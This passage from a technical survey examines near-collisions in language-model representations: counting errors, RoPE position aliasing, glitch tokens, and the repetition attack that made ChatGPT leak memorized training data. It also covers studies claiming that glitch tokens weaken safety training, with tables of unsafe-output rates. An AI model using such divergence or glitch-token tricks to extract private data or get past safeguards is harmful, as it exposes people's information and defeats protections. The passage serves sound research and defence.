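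Removing the block from Llama-3.2-1B did not help. The model still answered 8 for ten words, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average over lists of different words. The model then counted 8, 9 and 11 words correctly but answered 11 for a list of ten. The block is therefore only part of the cause. The error also depends on the kind of token. Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1 or 0 but answered 9 for ten copies of the digit 7.

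The probes had only one prompt for each length, and a longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probes may have detected the prompt's length rather than a count. This hardly matters for near-collisions, because either way a simple readout could tell the states apart and the model's later layers failed to use the difference. The image classifiers of Jacobsen and colleagues had the same weakness.

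Venkatesh's findings do not refute representational collapse, because the two studies cover different lengths. The probes stopped at 15 words, while Gemma's states came close to the limit of precision at around 50 digits. Venkatesh extended the lists to 40 words but reported only the models' answers for the longer lists. Collapse is thus a poor explanation for the errors on ten words, and a counting error alone is not evidence of a near-collision. Collapse remains a plausible cause of errors on rows of hundreds of tokens, but neither study tested whether a probe can still recover the count at that length, or whether moving the states apart corrects the answer.

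Commas may improve an answer for reasons unrelated to the distance between states. Commas, line breaks and vertical bars all corrected Llama-3.2-3B's count of ten words, even though a probe could tell the states apart without them. They did not help Llama-3.2-1B, and the paper's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B conflict.

### Repetition as an attack

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that repetition could also make a model leak training data. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely, it eventually diverged into unrelated text, some of which it had memorized word for word from its training data. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they checked for it.

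The researchers suspected that the model was confusing a run of repeated tokens with the start of a new document. Developers usually join many documents for training, with a special token at each boundary, and the model learns to ignore everything before that token. A long run of one word might have a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the last-layer query vectors of repeated tokens did approach the query vector of the start-of-text token. However, LLaMA 7B diverged without leaking training data, and the researchers could not inspect the internal states of ChatGPT, which did leak it.

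Yona and colleagues traced the divergence further in four open models. Language models often give the first token of a text far more attention than its content warrants, a pattern called an attention sink. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in an early layer then add very large values to its state, which makes later layers attend to it strongly. The first attention layer can detect the first token because that token has no others to attend to. In a long run of copies, each copy draws almost entirely on vectors identical to its own, so the layer marks it as if it were a first token. The effect required from 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama 3, and some words did not produce it at all.

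The near-collision here is between a repeated token and a first token, and the readout is the small set of neurons that respond to the mark. When the researchers set those neurons to zero, the unusually large states shrank. They also designed a patch that keeps the neurons' response at its ordinary level for every token except the first. The patch reduced the divergence in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. These interventions support the claim that the near-collision causes the divergence, although the researchers did not report how often the patch succeeds. They also found sequences without exact repetition that trigger the same neurons, so a filter for repeated words would miss some triggers.

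The link from divergence to leaked data is less clear. Yona and colleagues say they do not know how attention sinks lead to leaks. Their main example, from an open model with public training data, is a paraphrase of a web page rather than an exact copy.

A leak also requires the model to have memorized the text. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave two models the beginning of each. The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, completed only 3.5% of them word for word, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model not designed for conversation, completed 75%. This suggests that chat training made the memorized text harder to extract without removing it, and that repetition was one way to extract it.

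The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on August 30, 2023, and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI blocked the attack, and ChatGPT refused the request when reporters tried to reproduce it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. A filter can stop requests for endless repetition, but the model still contains memorized text and may diverge for other reasons.

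Later studies support this. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from proprietary models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged under repetition while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did not, but the study did not test whether the diverging text contained training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) concludes that extracting copyrighted training text remains a risk in commercial models despite their safeguards.

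## Can a model confuse one position with another in a long text?

A model can confuse two positions within a single attention calculation. In a long text, the same token can receive the same attention score at two different distances, a failure known as position aliasing. There is much less evidence that such ties make a whole model confuse two positions. Each attention score is only one of many numbers that contribute to the last-token state.

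### How rotary position embedding works

The inner product of a query and a key is the same wherever the two tokens are in the text, so a model needs another source of information about word order. Most current language models get this information from rotary position embedding (RoPE). Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries.

In Llama 3, a query or key in one head has 128 numbers. RoPE groups them into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. The model rotates each point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. From one token to the next, pair *n* turns by

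ωₙ = *B*^(−*n*/*h*) radians

where *h* is the number of pairs and *B*, the base, is a constant that the developers choose. The count starts at *n* = 0, so the first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57°) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

Because the query and the key both rotate, the angle between them changes only with the distance *m* between their tokens. The attention score is a sum of cosines, one for each pair:

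score(*m*) = *A*₀ cos(*m*ω₀ + φ₀) + *A*₁ cos(*m*ω₁ + φ₁) + …

The amplitude *A*ₙ depends on the lengths of the query's pair and the key's pair, and φₙ is the angle between those pairs before any rotation. The content of the query and key vectors determines both *A*ₙ and φₙ.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3, which has a base of 500,000. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 full turns and the slowest about 0.01 of a turn. The fast pairs respond to a shift of a single token but repeatedly return to the same angles, while the slow pairs barely change between neighboring tokens but don't repeat their angles within the text.

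### Four ways a score can fail

*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) defines four failures of a single attention head. Two involve the same token at different distances from the query, and the other two involve different tokens at the same distance.

| | The order reverses | The scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| One token at two distances | Position inversion: the token scores higher at the far position than at the near one | Position aliasing: the token has the same score at both positions |
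| Two tokens at one distance | Token inversion: the token that scored higher at distance zero now scores lower | Token aliasing: both tokens have the same score |

A tie here means that the scores are numerically equal in the computer's limited precision.

A toy head with a single pair can produce all four. If the pair turns by 1 radian per token, a token at distance *m* scores cos(*m*). The score is 1 at distance 0 and 0.9998 at distance 44, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. Both scores round to 1 in bf16, which is position aliasing. At distance 3 the score is −0.99, lower than at distance 44, which is position inversion. A second token, whose pair starts at a different angle, scores cos(*m* − 2). At distance 0 it scores −0.42, below the first token's 1, but at distance 3 it scores 0.54, above the first token's −0.99, which is token inversion. At distance 1 both tokens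 score 0.54, which is token aliasing. A real head adds up dozens of cosines with different speeds, so its scores are far less regular.

### Why long texts make scores unpredictable

The proof holds the query and the key fixed and picks the distance between them at random from a long range. A fast pair makes many turns over that range, so its angle is about equally likely to be anywhere on the circle and its cosine averages about zero. The angles of different pairs are nearly independent, so the sum of many such cosines approximately follows a bell curve centered on zero.

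If every pair turns fast enough for this, a token's scores at a near and a far position are like two random draws from the same curve, and the far score is higher half the time. The same applies to two tokens at the same distance. The difference between their scores is also a sum of cosines centered on zero, so it has the wrong sign half the time. Du and colleagues prove that the probability of each kind of inversion approaches 0.5 as the context grows.

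Current models are a long way from that limit. In Llama 3, the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to make one full turn, so at 32,768 tokens many pairs still change slowly and predictably. The bell curve also requires that no single pair dominate the sum, but Wu and colleagues found a clear exception in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In their sample of score differences between tokens, one slow pair accounted for 92% of the total squared amplitude, and it turned by only 0.54 radians (31°) over 32,768 tokens. They add that a head with a fixed number of pairs has a maximum score and a bell curve does not, so the scores can never match the curve exactly, however long the text is. The figure of 0.5 is therefore a limit under idealized conditions, not an error rate for existing models.

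### What a larger base does

Developers often raise the base when they extend a model's context, which slows the rotation of every pair except the first. At a base of 10,000, which Llama 2 uses, 60 of 64 pairs make at least one full turn within 32,768 tokens, compared with 42 at a base of 500,000.

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) explains that a head becomes less able to give similar tokens more attention than random ones as the distance to them increases, and it derives a minimum base for each context length. A model whose base is too small may still predict text well on average but lose the ability to retrieve information from far back.

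Du and colleagues prove that a larger base also has a drawback. It slows the rotation, so a head ranks one token over another more consistently, but moving a token by one position changes its score less. No base preserves a head's ability to distinguish both tokens and positions in a long context.

### Is there a limit at 62,832 tokens?

Two papers from early 2026 make the simpler claim that positions become indistinguishable once the slowest pair has completed a full turn. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026) takes the slowest speed to be 1/*B*. At a base of 10,000, a full turn then takes 2π × 10,000, or about 62,832 tokens, and Liu concludes that a model cannot tell position 0 from position 62,832.

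Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, use the same number, 62,832 tokens, to explain a drop in Qwen2.5-7B's reading comprehension. The model's F1 score, which measures how well its answers match the correct ones, fell from 0.56 to 0.30 as texts grew from 40% to 50% of the maximum length of 131,072 tokens. A distance of 62,832 tokens is 48% of that maximum.

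With 64 pairs, the slowest speed is *B*^(−63/64), slightly more than 1/*B*, so at a base of 10,000 the slowest pair takes about 54,400 tokens to make a full turn. A more serious problem is that the other pairs do not return to their starting angles at the same time. When the slowest pair completes its turn, the next three have made 1.15, 1.33 and 1.54 turns, which puts them 56°, 120° and 194° past their starting angles. If the eight slowest pairs all start at angle zero, their average cosine at that distance is about 0.06, compared with 1 at distance zero.

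At 62,832 tokens, four of the 64 pairs return almost exactly to their starting angles, after about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 turns. Most of the others do not, and the average cosine of the eight slowest pairs is close to zero. Liu's graph, in which the score falls smoothly from 1 to −1 and then rises back to nearly 1, shows the curve of a single pair, not of a whole head.

Several rotations together can identify positions over a much longer range than any one of them. For example, two wheels that repeat every 3 and every 5 steps repeat together only every 15. Liu mentions this principle to explain how slow pairs resolve the ambiguity of fast ones, but it also means that fast pairs can resolve the ambiguity of the slowest. The fastest pair never returns exactly to its starting angle, because no whole number of radians other than zero is a multiple of 2π. Position aliasing can still occur,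 even at distances much shorter than 62,832 tokens, because the head adds all the cosines into a single score and different sets of angles can have the same sum.

The explanation for Qwen2.5-7B also depends on the wrong base. Wang and colleagues assumed a base of 10,000 as typical of models of this size, but the model's published configuration sets it to 1,000,000. With that base, the slowest pair needs about 5.1 million tokens for a full turn and has completed only about 1% of one at 62,832 tokens, so a completed turn cannot explain the drop. Wang and colleagues put the start of the drop somewhat earlier than their formula predicts, and suggest that the model's attention may have been spread too thinly over the text.

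Liu also derives a stricter minimum base by assuming that small rotation errors multiply from layer to layer. For Llama-2-7B at its normal length of 4,096 tokens, this minimum is 72,394, about seven times the model's actual base. Liu calls models below this minimum "marginal but operational", but if they work, the minimum is not a strict requirement. The assumption that errors multiply is also doubtful, because each layer rotates newly computed queries and keys and does not pass the rotated vectors on to the next layer.

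### Measuring the failures in trained models

Wu and colleagues study two failures that they can measure with a trained model's own queries and keys. Semantic reversal is their name for token inversion, and they measure it as the share of distances at which the order of two tokens reverses. For example, a head processing the word "country" might score "France" above "chair" at distance zero but below it farther away. Positional insensitivity means that the score hardly changes when a token moves by one position. They measure it by

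response = |score(*m* + 1) − score(*m*)| / √(*A*₀² + *A*₁² + …)

and call the head insensitive at a given distance if the response is below a chosen threshold. Dividing by the amplitudes makes heads with large and small scores comparable. This is a broader failure than an exact tie between neighboring positions.

Avoiding one of these failures makes the other harder to avoid. Within a context of *M* tokens, the slow pairs turn by less than a fixed multiple of 1/*M* per token, so their contribution to the response shrinks as the context grows. To keep the response at the threshold, the fast pairs must contribute a growing share of the total amplitude. But the fast pairs also make the order of tokens fluctuate, so a larger share raises the minimum rate of reversals. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a given comparison between two tokens, there can be a context length beyond which a head must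 either exceed a chosen rate of reversals or become insensitive at every distance.

This theorem does not assume that all pairs have similar amplitudes, but it still requires the distribution of scores to be close to a bell curve. The paper also gives a formula for a length sufficient for such a limit to exist. For Qwen3-8B, that length is more than 100 million tokens at any error tolerance. The limit could be lower in some cases, but the theorem does not show that current models have reached it.

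#### RoPE Profiler

To find out which failure matters more for a given task, Wu and colleagues built RoPE Profiler. It saves queries and keys while a model completes an ordinary benchmark. Keeping these vectors fixed, it then calculates their scores at every distance up to the length of the input, without running the model again. A "Semantic Score" measures how rarely the order of two tokens reverses, and a "Positional Score" is the average response to a shift of one token. The tool ranks tasks on both scores and compares the ranks, so its diagnosis is relative to the other tasks in the set.

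The researchers applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources, with 2,211 examples per model. Reasoning tasks tended to be more prone to semantic reversal, and tasks that involved retrieving information by one of several keys were more prone to positional insensitivity. The settings ranked similarly in the two models, with a correlation of 0.66. The main exception was a task in which the model must name the item immediately before or after another in a list. In Llama it tended toward positional insensitivity, as one would expect, but in Qwen it was among the three settings most prone to reversal.

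They then changed the models without any training. For settings prone to reversal, they weakened the fast pairs in selected heads or stopped them from rotating. For the other settings, they strengthened the fast pairs. At best, accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. The largest gains were 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama.

Those two gains come from very small samples. Qwen's correct answers rose from one to six out of 25 on an object-counting task, and Llama's rose from zero to three out of 12 on the neighboring-item task. The researchers tried up to seven adjustments per setting and reported the best one on the same examples they used to compare them, so the gains would probably be smaller on new examples. On a larger test of 150 questions about the topics of a conversation, the best gains were 8 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama.

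Some adjustments sharply reduced accuracy. Multiplying the fast pairs' contribution by 2.5 cut Llama's accuracy on one retrieval task from 83% to zero. For Qwen, none of the adjustments improved the neighboring-item task, which suggests the diagnosis may have been wrong there. The researchers adjusted each setting only in the direction the diagnosis recommended, so the experiment cannot show whether the opposite direction would have worked as well. It does show that the balance between fast and slow pairs affects the answers.

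### From one score to the whole state

If a prompt lists 100 items and asks for the 40th, swapping the 40th and 41st items changes the correct answer, so the model needs to treat the two prompts differently. An attention head that gives an item the same score at both positions may not register the swap. But Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and others may still score the two positions differently.

The swap also changes the vectors, because each token's representation draws on the tokens before it. After the first layer, a moved item has a different key, and the tokens that follow it may too. The four failures, however, involve comparing scores for fixed vectors. A tied score is therefore not a near-collision of last-token states. To establish a near-collision, researchers would have to compare those states for both versions of the list and show that the output layer cannot distinguish them.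 Wu and colleagues acknowledge that linking a weakness in the scores to a wrong answer requires evidence about its effect on later computation.

Du and colleagues also tested complete models, and report that many heads and layers are not enough to overcome the limitations of RoPE. For example, according to their comment posted with *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, models optimized to find a particular fact in a long text struggle with the simple task of returning the *k*-th item in a list. This fits the theory, because finding a fact depends mainly on telling tokens apart, while counting to the *k*-th item depends on telling positions apart.

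However, models make similar mistakes in texts too short for long-range aliasing. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 usually misidentified the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet. An error on the *k*-th item of a long list could have the same unknown cause. To distinguish that cause from aliasing, researchers would need to show that errors increase at the distances where scores tie or, better still, that changing those scores corrects the answers.

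None of these studies tests an attack, although some jailbreaks depend on where text is placed. To exploit position aliasing, an attacker would need a harmful and a harmless arrangement of text that the whole model confuses, but a tie between two positions in one attention head does not provide that.

### A rival explanation: failing attention sinks

Models with RoPE often perform worse on texts longer than those in their training data. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a failure of the attention sink, which is usually the first token. Softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention even when no earlier token is relevant, and the sink absorbs that attention without mixing in unwanted information.

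The researchers found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B, a head's queries form one tight cluster and its keys another, on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so most scores are negative. The sink has an unusually short key, so its score with any query is near zero, which is higher than the negative scores of the other keys.

Rotation spreads both clusters out. The effect is limited within the training length, but in longer texts the clusters begin to overlap, and ordinary tokens get higher scores by accident. For example, if the sink scores 0 and 8,000 other tokens score −10, the sink receives about 73% of the attention. If the other scores rise to −5, its share falls below 2%. The head then mixes in information from thousands of irrelevant tokens. In a projection of one Llama head onto two dimensions, the clusters were no longer separated at 65,536 tokens, eight times the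 training length.

On this account, the model fails because it attends to the wrong tokens by default, even if the scores still distinguish one position from another. It also predicts that failures begin near the training length, a length that differs between models with the same rotation speeds. Du and colleagues, by contrast, focus on failures well within the context lengths that developers advertise. Both mechanisms could affect the same model.

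### Proposed fixes

Wertheimer and colleagues propose RoPE-ID, which rotates only some of the pairs in each head, and rotates them fast. The unrotated pairs keep the two clusters apart at any length. The fast pairs go through all their angles during training, so a longer text doesn't produce unfamiliar ones. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, RoPE-ID handled long inputs better than earlier methods that require no additional training. The result supports the attention-sink account only indirectly, because the change also makes token preferences more stable.

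Partial rotation does not remove the trade-off. Wu and colleagues show that unrotated pairs add a constant to a token's score. If the constant favors the correct token, it can prevent reversals at long distances. But it cancels out in a comparison of the same token at two positions, so only the rotating pairs can distinguish the positions.

Another common method, position interpolation, squeezes the positions of a long text into the range the model saw in training. To use a model trained on 8,192 tokens with texts of 32,768, it divides every position by four. This keeps the angles within the trained range but leaves neighboring tokens only a quarter as far apart. *3D-RPE*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, cites this loss of resolution as a reason for its alternative, which extends the rotation to three dimensions.

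In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues question the assumption, built into many position encodings, that distant tokens matter less. They find that trained models favor nearby tokens, but that attention over the whole text follows a U shape, high at both ends. They trace this shape to certain components that models learn under RoPE, and propose an encoding without the built-in decline in attention with distance.

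There is also evidence that models learn to avoid some of the dimensions that RoPE rotates. Chiang and Yogatama, in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, suggest that dimensions that rotate through a wide range of angles are hard to use for retrieval over long distances. In a controlled experiment, applying RoPE caused attention heads to make little use of some dimensions. If a head relies mainly on the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly, its token preferences should be more stable than a theory that assumes equal amplitudes predicts, but it has fewer dimensions to use.

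*Shuffle the Context* changes the training instead of the encoding. It assigns different position numbers to parts of the same text and trains the model to make consistent predictions across the versions. This makes the model less dependent on where a fact appears. But a model that learned to ignore position too thoroughly could do worse on tasks in which position determines the answer. It would be too invariant, like the image classifiers of Jacobsen and colleagues. Du and colleagues recommend a workaround that doesn't change the model, in which software breaks a long text into shorter pieces and has the model process them separately.

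## What goes wrong when tokens have nearly the same embedding?

If two tokens have nearly the same embedding, the first layer starts from nearly the same numbers for both, so the inputs can be hard to tell apart before attention begins. This happens to two groups of tokens. Near-duplicates, such as "now" and "Now", have similar embeddings because they mean almost the same thing. Glitch tokens, which can make a model produce wrong or bizarre output, have similar embeddings because the model learned almost nothing about them.

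### Near-duplicates

Most vocabularies have separate entries for a word's capitalized form, its plural and its form with a leading space. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that such near-duplicates made up 35% of the vocabulary of Llama 1 and 2, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's.

To see what a model does with perfect duplicates, the researchers gave each of the 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary a twin, randomly swapped tokens for their twins in the training text, and trained a small model on it. The twins' embeddings started at different random points and moved closer during training, reaching an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on language tasks using only one twin from each pair, it scored 71% whether tested with that twin or the other. The duplication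 slowed learning, so the model needed about 17% more data to reach the same performance.

Real near-duplicates, such as "now" and "Now", had an average similarity of only about 0.4. Merging each pair into one token hurt the model as much as removing 5% to 10% of its training text. The model was evidently using the differences between the two forms, so these pairs were not near-collisions for that model. They also offer little to an attacker, because the two forms rarely need different treatment.

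### Tokens the model hardly saw

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins brought glitch tokens to wide attention in early 2023. As Miyashita (2026) recounts in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, they found tokens near the center of the embedding space of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the models could not repeat correctly. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to repeat it, and the model answered "Distribute".

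The cause, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*, is that developers often build the vocabulary from one set of text and then train the model on another. They usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbors into a new token. A string that is common in the first set but rare in the second becomes a token that almost never appears in the model's training text.

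BPE also keeps shorter tokens in the vocabulary after merging them into longer ones. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". When the full name occurs, the tokenizer merges the fragment into the longer token, so the model doesn't receive the fragment as input.

A token's input embedding usually changes only when the token appears in the training text. If it never appears, the embedding keeps its small random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the model is trained with weight decay. But the token's output vector changes at every step. Softmax gives every token some probability, and training lowers the scores of all tokens except the correct one by subtracting a small multiple of the current hidden state from their output vectors. A token that is never correct receives only subtractions, so the output vectors of untrained tokens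 drift in a similar direction.

The input embeddings of these tokens are therefore close in distance, while their output vectors are close in direction. Two input embeddings of length 0.01 can't be more than 0.02 apart, wherever they point. This closeness alone doesn't prove that the model confuses the tokens, because many models rescale a vector before a layer acts on it, which moves short embeddings that point in different directions further apart. But the model has had no chance to learn what those directions mean.

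### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo's method uses both patterns and has three steps:

1. They set aside tokens that they cannot test automatically with ordinary text. Some tokens are only part of a character. Others are unreachable, meaning that converting the token to text and tokenizing that text again gives a different result.
2. They rank the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. If the model has separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. If it uses one table for both, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and rank the others by their cosine distance from this average (1 minus the cosine similarity).
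3. They test the top 2% with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce an ordinary token. They confirm a candidate as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

The researchers checked the method on OLMo v1.7, an open model whose training data is public. The rankings closely matched how often each token appeared in that data. They confirmed 191 tokens when they ran the third step on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 175 when they ran it on only the top 2%.

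In most of the models examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. The differences between models support the explanation that tokens end up under-trained when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different data. GPT-NeoX 20B uses nearly the same tokenizer as OLMo but had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, probably because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 and 103, while two GPT-2 models had 49 and 67. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

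The method misses the tokens it sets aside in the first step and any token that the model saw often but still handles badly.

### Finding glitch tokens from behavior

Li and colleagues call a token a glitch token if a model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Testing a whole vocabulary this way took 4 to 11 hours per model, so they built a faster method, GlitchHunter, based on their finding that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space.

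GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbors, divides the network into dense clusters and tests a 5% sample of each cluster. It keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens, rebuilds the network from them and repeats the process until the set of remaining tokens stops shrinking. Across eight models, an average of 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens. But it found only 63.20% of all glitch tokens, ranging from 45% in ChatGLM-6B to 80% in Vicuna-13B. It is likely to miss glitch tokens that are scattered among normal ones, or so few in their cluster that the sample doesn't include them.

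The behavioral definition covers far more tokens than poor training can explain. Li and colleagues' results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues' glitch tokens include ordinary words such as "hierarchy", and on average they made up 2% to 3.4% of the text in three popular datasets of instructions and conversations. Tokens that common are unlikely to have been rare in training. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 also shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, although they use the same tokenizer. Many of these tokens probably have well-formed embeddings and fail for another reason, such as the difficulty of counting letters, so a failed test is not evidence of a near-collision.

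*GlitchProber* (2024) instead examines the model's intermediate layers. It uses a small sample of hand-labeled tokens to train a classifier that recognizes glitch tokens from the attention scores and the activity of the small networks in those layers. The classifier may miss types of glitch token that are not in the sample.

GlitchMiner, which Miyashita describes briefly, uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next. It doesn't assume that glitch tokens form a pattern in embedding space. But it could miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence, such as one it always replaces with the same wrong word when asked to repeat it.

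Miyashita's own method needs only the table of output vectors and never runs the model. It uses singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which the output vectors extend and gives each vector's coordinates along them. A token's score is the sum of the sizes of its coordinates:

score = |*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + … + |*c*_d|

The decomposition rotates the vectors without changing their lengths, so a low score generally means a short output vector. Miyashita flags every token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this flagged 9,819 tokens (4.88% of the vocabulary), including Chinese lottery spam and a glitch token that users had already reported. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control characters, which Miyashita considers redundant rather than true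 glitch tokens. Miyashita did not measure how many flagged tokens malfunction or how many glitch tokens the method misses. The method would miss a token with a poor input embedding but an output vector of normal length.

### Repairing glitch tokens

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested every token in ten open models on repetition, spelling and counting. In each model, 12% to 20% of tokens failed at least one test. The paper also cites user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem is not limited to old models.

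One way to repair a glitch token is to give the model the same text in different tokens. The obvious method is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. Normal tokens broke because the tokenizer builds many of them from glitch tokens. For example, without the rule for "rastructure", it can no longer build "Infrastructure".

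GlitchPatch therefore leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces glitch tokens in its output. For each glitch token, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, estimates which will work best and tests up to eight of them on the model. If one passes, GlitchPatch saves it in a table of replacements. Otherwise, it keeps the original token. The table applies to only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after further training.

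This fixed an average of 85% of glitch tokens. Three methods that intervene inside the model fixed fewer. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component, fixed 71%. GlitchEdit, which blends a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbors, fixed 58%. GlitchProber's repair mode, which corrects the activity of selected neurons, fixed 25%. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens had no alternative spelling, mostly because they were already single bytes or very short pieces.

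The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. The researchers asked five models to answer questions about names, copy sentences and complete code, all of which contained glitch tokens. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 68%.

These repairs also test what causes the failures. GlitchPatch changes the tokens but not the text, so most of the failures must come from the tokens rather than the strings they spell. GlitchEdit changes only the embedding, which suggests that the embedding is the source in many cases. Neither result shows that the failures happen because glitch tokens' embeddings are close to one another. An embedding that carries no useful information would cause the same failures even if it were far from all the others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to move untrained embeddings apart without making them more like those of normal tokens.

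### Do glitch tokens weaken safety training?

Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could help an attacker get past a model's safeguards by giving it inputs unlike those it was trained on. Such an attack would differ from those that substitute ordinary tokens for control tokens, because an untrained token has no established meaning to imitate.

Li and colleagues report a single example of harmful output, in which a glitch token made text-davinci-003 reply with an insult. They also found that answers to prompts with glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens, so an attacker might use glitch tokens to waste computing power.

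*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) makes the strongest claim, that glitch tokens readily bypass safety mechanisms. The paper also introduces GlitchEdit and reports that it reduced the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. Tang, Qi and colleagues disclosed their findings to nine AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the GlitchPatch study, researchers wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and included a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to unsafe output.

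| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Average | 23.4 | 21.2 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 6.1 |

An AI judge labeled the outputs as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled outputs, so its errors could be as large as the difference between the two best methods. The drop from 23.4% to 6.1% is much larger than that difference. Since GlitchPatch does not alter the text, the way the tokenizer had divided the text affected whether the models complied.

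The study does not report how often the models complied with the same requests without a glitch token, and the abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also gives rates only before and after repair. Without this figure, we cannot tell how much a glitch token helps an attacker. If the plain requests had produced unsafe output 5% of the time, adding a glitch token would have raised the rate by about 18 percentage points. If they had produced it 20% of the time, the token would have added only about 3 points, and most of the improvement after repair would have had some other cause. For example, splitting a string into unusual pieces might itself make a model more likely to refuse.

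The starting rates in the two studies also differ widely, at 96.36% and 23.4%. *GlitchPatch* does not explain the difference, which could come from the choice of models, tokens or requests.

Even if glitch tokens weaken safety training, near-collisions may not be the reason. The GlitchPatch study drew its tokens at random from all those that had failed a test, which numbered 15,878 in Llama-3.1-70B. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 462 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 70B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. If the number is similar in Llama 3.1, only about 30 of the 1,000 requests contained such a token, yet 173 requests led to unsafe output. Most of the unsafe outputs would then involve tokens that do not meet Land and Bartolo's standard for being under-trained, although some may still be poorly trained.

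The repair results also suggest that failing the tests and producing unsafe output are only loosely related. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left nearly twice as much unsafe output.

Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens found in one model also create safety risks in models with different tokenizers, which raises a similar doubt about the attack. A different tokenizer may split the same string into several well-trained tokens, leaving no badly formed embedding to exploit. If the string still works, something else about it, such as its strangeness, must be at least partly responsible. Researchers could test whether an attack depends on under-trained embeddings by comparing confirmed under-trained tokens with equally strange strings of normal tokens in the same requests.

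### Preventing glitch tokens

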